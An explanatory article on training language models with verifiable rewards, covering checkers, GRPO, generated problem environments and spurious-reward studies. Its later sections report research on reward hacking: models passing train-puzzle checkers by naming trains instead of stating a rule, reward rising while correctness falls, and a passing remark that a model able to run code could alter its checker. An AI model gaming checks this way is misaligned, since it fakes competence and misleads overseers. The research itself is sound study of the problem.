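# Curated knowledge and generated environments as ground truth for training language models

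## How a source of truth becomes a training signal

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it has learned. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection. They then train it to answer questions well, often by reinforcement learning, in which each of the model's answers is scored and the model is adjusted to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People can do the scoring, but they are slow and expensive at the scale of modern training. Developers therefore often use a program that checks each answer against something they already trust, such as an answer key, an encyclopedia or the rules of a puzzle.

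For example, a developer might store the question "A film starts at 19:40 and ends at 23:05. How many minutes does it last?" with its answer, 205. The model writes out some arithmetic and finishes with "so the film lasts 205 minutes". A short program compares the last number in that text with the stored answer and returns 1 because the two match. If the model had converted 3 hours 25 minutes to 325 minutes, the program would have returned 0.

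The stored 205 is the ground truth, which here means whatever the training treats as correct when it grades an answer. A misprint in an answer key is therefore also ground truth, and training will push the model towards it. The short program is the checker (most papers say "verifier"), and the number it returns is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples answers to thousands of questions, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

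*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored answers with a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a fixed rule that gives a correct answer a set score and any other answer zero. Its training set held 29,946 prompts. About a quarter were school word problems from GSM8K, a similar number were competition problems from MATH, and the rest contained instructions that a program can check were followed. For the word problems, the checker extracted the final number and compared it with the label, as in the film example. The smaller of two models, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K's test questions. The larger model scored 93.5% both before and after the training.

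The training objective also contains a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. A reward for arithmetic does not measure whether the model still writes decent prose, and *Tulu 3* found that models that drifted further usually had lower average scores on its other tests.

### From rewards to changes in the model

A reward of 1 carries little information alone. If the model nearly always answers a question correctly, one more correct answer is no reason to change anything. Training needs to know how far an answer did better or worse than the model usually does on that question, and this quantity is the advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a separate network to predict the usual reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it. The method introduced there, group relative policy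 optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and takes the group's own average as the yardstick:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers the film question eight times and three answers are right. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 3/8 = 0.375. The squared distances from the mean are 0.391 for each right answer and 0.141 for each wrong one. The standard deviation is the square root of their average, 0.234, which is 0.484. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about −0.77.

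The training program then assigns each answer's advantage to every token in it. Tokens in the three right answers become more likely and tokens in the five wrong ones less likely, within a limit on how far one update may move any probability. A correct first line of arithmetic therefore loses probability along with the mistake that follows it, but such misassignments should average out over many questions and samples. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question. Its rewards came from a learned reward model, so GRPO and RLVR are separate inventions, although developers now commonly use them together.

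When rewards are either 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on p, the share of answers that pass. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that a passing answer has the advantage √((1−p)/p) and a failing one −√(p/(1−p)). With p = 3/8 this gives the two numbers above. If only one answer in eight passes, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If seven pass, they get +0.38 each and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore can't reinforce right answers that the model never produces.

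The formula uses only the rewards, not whether the answers are true. If the checker wrongly passes one of the five wrong answers, four of the eight answers earn a 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages become +1 and −1. The wrongly passed answer's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1, and each right answer's advantage falls from +1.29 to +1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

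### Two kinds of reference

Checkers rely on two main kinds of trusted material. A curated source is a collection of knowledge that people select, check and maintain, such as an encyclopedia, a database or an answer key. A generated environment is a program that produces problems or simulated worlds on demand, together with a way to check answers. Both kinds require obtaining evidence from the reference that bears on the answer, comparing the answer with that evidence, and converting the result into a reward, and any of these steps can fail.

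With an answer key, the evidence is the entry for the question, and errors tend to come from reading the model's answer. If the model had written "205 minutes, or 3 hours and 25 minutes", a checker that takes the last number would have found 25 and returned 0. *Tulu 3* reports that a more flexible way of extracting answers could raise scores on MATH by up to 10 points, with no change in the model. Comparing the extracted answer with the key can also fail, because "1/2" and "0.5" are equal in value but different as strings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewrites that were all mathematically identical to the reference answer.

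When the source of truth is a collection of documents, the training system has to find the relevant evidence before it can check an answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models to make fewer false statements by checking whole answers against web pages. They stored up to ten pages for each training question. When the model answers, a search program retrieves the passages most relevant to the answer, and a second language model checks the answer against them for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any. This reward can be wrong if a page is wrong, the stored pages omit the fact in question, the search returns the wrong passages, or the second model misreads them. Because only contradictions are penalized, a false statement passes if no retrieved passage addresses it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the stored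 pages may not capture all the relevant information, and they call their reward a proxy for true correctness.

Generated environments use programs rather than a library as their source of truth. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a question template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. In its sorting environment, the generator draws a random list, the template turns it into a request to sort the numbers in ascending order, and the checker compares the model's list with the output of an ordinary sorting program. The developers can trust this reference answer because the checker may run code, while the model must work out the answer in text.

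Some environments don't need a solver. For Sudoku, the generator blanks out cells of a completed grid, and the checker tests whether the model's grid obeys the rules. For calculus, the generator can pick a function, differentiate it and give the model the derivative to integrate, so the program never has to integrate anything itself.

Errors here come from the code. If a puzzle has several solutions, a checker that stores only one will reject the others, which is why Zeng and colleagues check Sudoku grids against the rules. The template may also describe a slightly different task from the one the checker tests. For example, a sorting checker that tested only whether the numbers ascend would accept "1, 2, 3" for every list. If the model can run programs on the machine where the checker is stored, it may be able to alter the checker.

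### False accepts and false rejects

Each of these failures affects training as either a false accept, where the checker passes a wrong answer, or a false reject, where it fails a right one. Let a be the probability that a wrong answer passes and b the probability that a right answer fails. The developer decides what counts as "right". An answer that reaches 205 because two mistakes cancel is a false accept if only sound reasoning should earn the reward, but it is right if only the number matters.

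A right answer earns 1 with probability 1 − b, so its expected reward is 1 − b. A wrong answer earns 1 with probability a, so its expected reward is a. The difference is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If a checker passes 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (b = 0.2), a right answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, a gap of 0.7. With a perfect checker the gap would be 1. Statisticians call this gap Youden's index. It is 0 for a checker that passes answers at random half the time (a = b = 0.5) and for one that passes everything (a = 1, b = 0).

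*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by the gap divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. With the share of right answers still at three in eight and a large group, a perfect checker gives a difference of 1 ÷ 0.484, or about 2.07. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the difference is 0.7 ÷ 0.481, or about 1.46, so the model still moves towards right answers, but more slowly. When the gap is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and when it is negative, training favours wrong ones.

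Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker had no false accepts and 10.4% false rejects, while a language model used as the checker had 33.6% false accepts and 16.2% false rejects. The gap between the rates of accepting correct and incorrect answers is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. At the same gap, false accepts appear to do more damage than false rejects.

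A developer who knows how often the checker passes wrong answers (a) and fails right ones (b) can correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward r with (r − a) ÷ (1 − a − b). In the running example, where a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail −0.14. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. GRPO's rescaling would cancel the correction, so the researchers use the corrected values in place of the usual advantages.

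All of this assumes, as Cai and colleagues state explicitly, that the rates a and b are the same for every question and answer. It also assumes that, among answers that are equally right or wrong, the checker's mistakes don't depend on how the model wrote them. Real checkers often break these conditions. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors, whose rates stay fixed during training, from systematic errors, whose rates can change because the model may learn to trigger or avoid them.

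Suppose a checker is perfect except that it passes every answer that opens with a certain phrase, and one wrong answer in ten opens that way. An audit before training would find a = 0.1 and b = 0, a gap of 0.9, which would satisfy the developer. But answers with the phrase always earn a reward of 1, while other answers earn it only if they are correct, so training makes the phrase more common and a rises. Once every answer opens with the phrase, a is 1, the gap is 0 and learning has stopped. In controlled experiments, Egashira and colleagues produced stalls of this kind, as well as outright collapse when the rewarded habit interfered with the task.

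### What "trusted" would have to mean

A reference can be trusted as ground truth if it is correct, complete, current, independent of the model it is used to grade, and hard to satisfy without doing the task. A reference that meets only four of these criteria can still mislead.

The first test is correctness. If the key wrongly lists 215 as the answer to the film question, every right answer fails and 215 passes. Wrong entries can be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions about databases. The test also assumes that a correct entry exists. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists "objective truth" first among the properties that make a task trainable, meaning that everyone agrees what good solutions are. Ambiguous or disputed questions lack this property.

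A complete reference covers every acceptable answer and every fact that an answer might state. When a reference has gaps, a checker that accepts only supported statements will reject true statements that the reference omits, while a checker that rejects only contradicted statements will accept invented ones.

Keeping the reference up to date matters mostly for curated sources. The correct order of a sorted list doesn't change, but a country's prime minister does, and a model that gives the new name loses reward if the source still has the old one. Storing copies of pages before training, as Chen and colleagues did, means the reference is only as recent as the copies.

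Independence fails most clearly when the model supplies its own reference answers, as in methods that treat the majority answer among its samples as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the share of accurate rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps while the reward kept rising. Milder dependence is common. For example, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models and checked them with a larger Qwen3 model, so the models may share blind spots, although the web pages came from elsewhere.

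The last test concerns reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. Some language models used as checkers will approve a response that is just a colon. A contradiction check has a less extreme version of this weakness, because an answer that makes no claims will pass it. Chen and colleagues want the model to admit when it doesn't know something, and they rely on the penalty for drifting from the starting model to keep it giving the correct answers it already knew.

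## Problems written and checked by programs in Reasoning Gym and RLVE-Gym

Reasoning Gym and RLVE-Gym are open libraries of generated environments for training language models to reason. Questions with known answers are expensive to collect, and a model trained long enough on a fixed set stops improving, but a generator can keep producing new problems. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced over 100 generators, with subjects ranging from algebra to board games. Zeng and colleagues built RLVE-Gym, which has 400 environments, to test their training method, RLVE.

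### How an environment writes and checks a problem

Each RLVE-Gym environment has a question template, a generator that takes a difficulty level (a whole number from 0 upwards), and a checker that returns a reward between −1 and 1. In the sorting environment, the level sets the length of the list.

The Sudoku generator gets a new completed grid by shuffling a standard one in ways that keep it valid, such as exchanging all the 1s and 3s. A small grid might look like this:

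```
1 2 3 4
3 4 1 2
2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1
```

In a solved 4×4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2×2 block contains the digits 1 to 4. Suppose the first row of the original grid begins with 1 2 and the third with 2 1, and the generator blanks those four cells. The model can restore the original digits, or it can begin the first row with 2 1 and the third with 1 2. Both grids obey the rules, so both pass. The checker also has to confirm that the answer keeps the printed digits, because otherwise a model could submit the same valid grid for every puzzle. In RLVE-Gym, a valid grid earns 1, a grid that breaks a rule earns 0, and text that the checker can't read as a grid earns −1.

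In the integration environment, the generator might build the function x² sin x and use a standard algebra package to differentiate it, which gives 2x sin x + x² cos x. The model has to find a function with this derivative. The checker differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the derivative in the question, so it also accepts x² sin x + 7, because the constant disappears. If the generator had instead drawn a random function to integrate, it might have picked sin(x)/x, whose integral has no formula in elementary functions.

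In both examples the checker does less work than the model. The difference is larger for a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. The generator puts the points in a random order, links each to the next, which guarantees a route, and adds other links to hide it. With 15 points there are about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and no known method for finding a route stays fast as networks grow. The checker only has to confirm that the answer lists every point once and that the 14 links between consecutive points exist.

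This environment also gives partial credit. The reward is the share of real links in the answer, raised to the fifth power, so a route with 13 real links out of 14 earns 0.69. For sorting, the reward is the share of numbers in the right position, raised to the tenth power, so a list of ten with two numbers swapped earns 0.11. Partial credit lets a model learn from a problem it never solves completely, because its sampled answers can still earn different rewards.

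Other environments have no such shortcut, so their checkers must compute the answer. Many come from programming competitions, where contestants write a program and judges run it on test cases. RLVE-Gym instead gives the model a single test case and requires it to work out the output in text, while the checker runs a known solution program.

Zeng and colleagues don't let the model use a tool that the checker uses, because they want to train the reasoning behind a procedure such as sorting, not just get the result. They compare this to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand even though a calculator is more reliable. They expect long manual work to teach habits such as breaking a problem into parts, checking intermediate results and backtracking, which might then help with other tasks.

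### Adjusting the difficulty

RLVE tries to avoid problems so easy or so hard that all the sampled answers earn the same reward, which would teach the model nothing. It stores a lowest and a highest difficulty level for each environment, both initially 0, and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an environment at random, then a level at random between its lowest and highest.
2. Generate a problem at that level, sample several answers from the model and check them.
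3. If the problem came from the highest level, add its answers to a running count of attempts and of correct answers.
4. When the attempts reach a minimum, set at eight times the number of answers sampled per problem, compute the share that were correct. If it is at least 90%, raise the highest level by one. Reset both counts whether or not the level rose.
5. If the range now covers more than four levels, raise the lowest level until it covers four.

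With 16 answers per problem, for instance, the minimum is 128 attempts, of which 116 must be correct. As the highest level rises from 0 to 3, the lowest stays at 0. When the highest reaches 4, the lowest rises to 1, and training no longer includes the easiest problems. The highest level never falls, even if the model later gets worse at the task. In the sorting environment, lists have about three numbers at level 0, eight at level 10 and twenty at level 20.

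Zeng and colleagues compared this adaptive rule with fixed ranges by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on sorting and multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the model eventually mastered every problem, so the share of useful problems fell to zero. With wide ranges, some problems always remained useful, but far fewer than under the adaptive rule. The adaptive rule did as well as or better than even the fixed range of 0 to 20, which matched the difficulty of the test problems almost exactly, an advantage a developer would not normally have.

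A developer could tune the range by hand for one task, but could hardly do so for hundreds. When the researchers trained models on 256 environments together, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments, because a level means something different in each one. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all these levels but still produced lower accuracy.

Stojanovski and colleagues found a similar benefit in a simpler experiment on spelling words backwards. They began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever performance passed 70% over 20 training steps. The model learned faster than one that saw all word lengths from the start and finished with better results on the longest words.

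### What training on generated problems achieved

Reasoning Gym's main experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Stojanovski and colleagues first trained it on several tasks from one category and tested it on a different task from the same category. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition, which consists largely of pattern puzzles. Each test had 50 problems, so one problem is worth 2 points and the smallest gains could be due to chance.

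They then tested whether training in one category helped in others. The table gives accuracy before training and the change after it, in percentage points. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Test category | Before (%) | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
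| ARC (abstract grid puzzles) | 6.5 | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Games | 8.4 | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |

Thirteen of the sixteen results are gains, and some are large, but better reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. The training also rewarded correct formatting. The table excludes that bonus, but a model that has learned to put its answer where the checker can find it will also score higher on accuracy. The geometry score before training was 0.8%, which is low enough to suggest that formatting may have been part of the problem.

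The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta, on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, then tested them on GSM8K and MATH, two public benchmarks outside the library. On GSM8K, each model gained 0.5 points, which is well within the margin of error. On MATH, Qwen gained 9.7 points, from 48.5% to 58.2%, and Llama gained 1.1, from 45.1% to 46.2%. The standard error of each gain is about 0.9 points, so Qwen's gain is clearly real, but Llama's may be due to chance.

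Zeng and colleagues tested transfer more strictly by setting aside 50 of RLVE-Gym's environments and drawing 50 problems from each. They trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the other environments. Every model's accuracy on the unseen environments rose with the number of training environments. A single environment can produce unlimited problems, so the gain came from more varied tasks rather than more data.

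The best-known result for RLVE-Gym comes from training on all 400 of its environments. The starting model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had already received over 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems and had stopped improving. Another 1,100 GPU hours on RLVE-Gym raised its average across six public benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours raised it by 0.49.

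The model had exhausted its original problems, so almost any good new ones might have helped. A second comparison addresses this objection. Zeng and colleagues took a model with no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning and trained one copy on RLVE-Gym and another on DeepMath-103K, a curated set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The copy trained on RLVE-Gym finished about 2 points higher on average, although the other did about as well on AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepMath-103K had cost about $138,000 to build and used about 127,000 processor hours. The researchers wrote all 400 RLVE-Gym environments by hand, after finding that language models couldn't yet do it reliably.

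### Which generators help, and whether images work

A generator can produce valid problems that teach a model little. In *REASONING CORE*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) wrote 50 generators and examined what makes them useful. They mostly used supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce a stored answer and no checker scores its attempts. When problems from these generators made up a fifth of the training text, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, rose from 33.1 to 41.7. Its scores on three reasoning benchmarks rose by between 0.6 and 1.7 points. The same share of Reasoning Gym problems raised the DROP score to 39.2 but lowered the score on BBH, one of the three reasoning benchmarks, from 43.6 to 40.7.

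Sileo and colleagues trained a much smaller model separately on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks. It made almost no progress on 45 of them and nearly mastered six. Tasks on which it ended in between tended to help most with other reasoning tests, which is consistent with the case for adjusting difficulty to the model. Board and grid tasks helped less, partly because their long descriptions use up the training budget. Sudoku still helped little after the researchers allowed for length, so a task can have an excellent checker and still be of little use for training.

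The form of the stored answer also mattered. For finding the shortest route through a network, training the model on a full record of a standard algorithm's steps worked worse than training it on the route alone, and shortening the records did not close the gap. The researchers also found no ranking of tasks that held for all models. When they compared pairs of Reasoning Gym tasks, the same task was better for two sizes of one model in 88% of pairs, but for either size and a model from another family in only about 70%. These findings come from supervised training of small models, and reinforcement learning may favour different tasks.

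An audit by the same researchers found material defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks, including an integration task whose stored answer could be the unsolved integral.

Problems with images are harder to generate because each picture must match its question and answer. *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by determining the answer before drawing the picture. In a simple geometry environment, the program picks two angles of a triangle at random, say 55° and 70°, and subtracts them from 180° to get the third, 55°. It then draws the triangle with the third angle marked "x = ?". The checker uses the answer already computed, so it doesn't have to interpret the picture.

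TRON contains 520 such environments and uses a version of RLVE's difficulty rule. Training on them raised the average score across ten public benchmarks by 2.62 points for Qwen3-VL-4B, 2.50 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3.13 for Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B.

Yang and colleagues also trained versions of the first model on a single category each. The version trained on mathematical images gained 20 points on a maze test, but this may be only six problems, since the scores move in steps of one thirtieth. On MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematical diagrams, that version lost about 2 points, while the version trained on charts and diagrams gained 1.5. The researchers conclude that transfer depends more on the operations a task requires, such as reading values from a figure, than on what the picture looks like. The model trained on all five categories had the highest average.

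### Whether fresh problems rule out memorisation

A model could memorize the solutions to small generated problems. There are only 288 valid 4×4 Sudoku grids, for example, so a generator that stays at that size will soon repeat its solutions. Stojanovski and colleagues write that generation "eliminates memorization concerns by ensuring that no two generated instances are identical", which is too strong for problems this small but true in practice for 9×9 grids, of which there are more than 10²¹.

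A larger difficulty is that the test problems may not be new to the model, even when the training problems are. MATH is a fixed public collection, and a model may have been trained on web copies of its problems and solutions before any reinforcement learning began. Any kind of further training might then make the model better at recalling them.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how misleading such a test can be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points when they rewarded answers at random, 13.8 points when they rewarded answers for their format, and 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong label. The paper's 2026 conference version reports a 29.1-point gain from correct rewards, so the gain from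 random rewards was almost three quarters as large.

Random rewards favour neither right nor wrong answers, so the gain comes instead from GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a limit of 20%. A token with probability 0.85 may move between 0.68 and 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit takes effect. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often. When it falls below 0.68, the limit blocks further pushes down, but the upper limit never blocks pushes up, so on average the token becomes more likely. A token at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and its probability tends to stay where it is.

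Random rewards can thus strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. For Qwen on MATH-500, this was often the right answer, and researchers disagree about why. Shao and colleagues attribute this to useful habits from earlier training, such as reasoning by writing code. Wu and colleagues argue that the model was recalling answers it had seen.

To test for recall, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% of them from the partial text. Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and correctly answered 2%. This is strong evidence that Qwen had been trained on much of MATH-500, but it doesn't establish that recall caused the gains from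 random rewards.

The researchers therefore wrote a generator of arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with up to 20 operations. Since the answers often have long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, the checker gives partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

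Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The program adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,586.5, the absolute error lowers the reward by 0.25 and the relative error lowers it by almost nothing, so the reward is about 0.75.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained with correct rewards and surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, while inverted rewards, given for wrong answers, caused performance to collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from recall.

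That conclusion fits the results, but the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in more than being new. Long calculations require precision at every step, and strengthening a model's existing habits may do little for precision even if it would help with a newly written competition problem. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards on training data that apparently does not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's own, and describes their main effect as changing how varied the model's outputs are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the recall explanation and traces recall to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, which could also happen with a question the model had never seen.

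Part of the gain may be recovered ability rather than learning. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply lowers the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent improvement only restored what the model could do without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement-learning papers, arguing that a trained model should at least outperform the original model with ordinary prompting.

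### The difference between Qwen and Llama

These studies make recall a possible explanation for Reasoning Gym's results on MATH, where Qwen gained 9.7 points and Llama 1.1. Shao and colleagues report that spurious rewards that work on Qwen models often fail on Llama3 and OLMo2, another open family. But neither they nor Wu and colleagues repeated the Reasoning Gym experiment, which used smaller models and mostly accurate rewards.

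Some of Wu and colleagues' own results also suggest that recall isn't the whole explanation. Spurious rewards did little for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the Qwen model in Reasoning Gym was also instruction-tuned. With correct rewards, Qwen overtook its best-of-16 score on fresh arithmetic, but Llama did not overtake its own, so Qwen may simply learn more from accurate rewards than Llama does. A direct test would be to train both 3-billion-parameter models in Reasoning Gym, with correct rewards and with random ones, and then give them newly written competition problems.

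The case for generated environments is stronger when the test problems are also new. RLVE-Gym's 50 held-out environments meet this condition, although all four models in that experiment descend from Qwen. Sileo and colleagues found gains in models from other families, but they used supervised training and tested on public benchmarks.

### What the rules leave out

Every answer these programs certify follows from rules their programmers wrote. A generator can produce a problem in which a train leaves Lyon at 9:10 and takes two hours, and the checker can confirm that it arrives at 11:10, but neither program can verify that such a train exists. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that subjects requiring extensive knowledge are hard to capture with generators.

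A generator that needs facts has to get them from a person or a collection. SynLogic, another library of generated puzzles, has an environment that builds logical expressions from everyday statements labeled true or false. Sileo and colleagues found that it labels "the Great Wall of China is visible from space" as true, though the claim is false for the unaided eye. The program can apply the rules of logic correctly and still reward a wrong answer, because it doesn't check whether the labels are right.

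## Checkers that accept wrong answers, in train puzzles and access rules

A checker's code can run exactly as its programmer intended and still pass wrong answers, because it tests something narrower than the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues studied this problem with train puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that separates the two groups and write it in a logic language that a program can run. In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

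The checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels. It can't compare the rule with a stored one, because there are many ways to write the same rule. But the answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" also produces the right labels, so it passes, although it could not classify any other train.

Some models listed the eastbound trains explicitly in this way, while others gave a list that looked like a rule. In one puzzle, GPT-5 answered that a train is eastbound if it has one of several individually named cars, which amounts to naming the trains.

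### Renaming the trains

To fix this, researchers can run the model's answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour and other properties. If train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, the red-car rule still gives the right labels, but "train0 is eastbound" refers to a train that no longer exists. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test uses only the final answer, so researchers can apply it to commercial models whose reasoning they can't inspect.

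They gave 1,000 puzzles to 16 models or settings. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, showed the clearest pattern. Users can choose how much reasoning GPT-5-mini does before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 8% |
| Medium | 32 | 23% |
| High | 84 | 44% |

(The paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 at high effort.) Helff and colleagues suggest that models may spend extra computation on finding shortcuts rather than on better reasoning. The last column shows that the model did both at high effort. It found real rules for about 110 of the hardest puzzles and took shortcuts on 59, so about a third of the answers that the original checker accepted for these puzzles did not contain a real rule.

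GPT-5 took only four shortcuts in total, while GPT-5-nano, the smallest version, took them on 184 of the hardest 250 puzzles. None of the eight models classed as trained without RLVR took any. This suggests that RLVR encourages shortcuts, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so the researchers had to assume which of its models had received RLVR. Two openly documented OLMo-3 models that had received it also took no shortcuts, though OLMo-3.1, a later version with a longer run of RLVR, took 13.

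A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score levelled off, and by the end the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, they stayed together. The original checker therefore caused the shortcuts in this experiment.

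All of this evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, and the researchers leave open whether other kinds of reasoning show the same pattern. The renaming test also catches only answers that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by all its properties and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass the renaming test but generalize little better than a list of names. Checking the rule on newly generated trains should catch it.

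### When reward rises and correctness falls

The model in this experiment earned more reward without getting better at the task, which is reward hacking in the sense used so far. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a stricter version, in which the reward rises while the share of correct answers falls. They assume a checker that never rejects a right answer. If the checker accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those accepted are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q).

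Suppose that the checker accepts 60% of answers early in training and 10% of those are wrong. The model is then correct 54% of the time. If acceptance later reaches 80% but 40% of accepted answers are wrong, the model is correct only 48% of the time. The reward has risen by 20 points and correctness has fallen by 6. In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

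The left side is the loss from accepted answers shifting towards wrong ones, and the right side is the gain from accepting more answers. The shift can reinforce itself because the model generates its own training examples. The more often it produces wrong answers that pass the checker, the more those answers contribute to the next update.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record without outside information. Suppose two developers use the same train checker, but only one regards a list of labels as a correct answer. The checker gives both the same rewards, so their training and logs are identical. No program given only those logs can determine which developer has a problem, and no correction based on them can be guaranteed to reduce wrong accepted answers without also reducing right ones. Someone who reads the logs may notice the lists, but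 only because they already know what a rule should look like. The renaming test supplies this kind of outside knowledge automatically. More generally, Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of accepted answers for correctness and using the results to adjust the training.

### A task with a computable true reward

Researchers can rarely see where reward and quality diverge on individual answers, because developers who had an exact measure of quality for every answer would normally train on it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that makes this possible, in which rulebooks decide whether a software agent may use a tool. Ten features describe each situation, including the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data, giving 124,416 possible combinations. A program checks the rules in order, and the first one that matches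 allows or blocks the action. The model has to state the decision and explain which features led to it.

Because a program can run the rulebook on every combination, it can work out which features really mattered. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The true score rests on two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set. Recall (R) is the share of such a set that the explanation cites, using whichever set it covers best. The score combines them as

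F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

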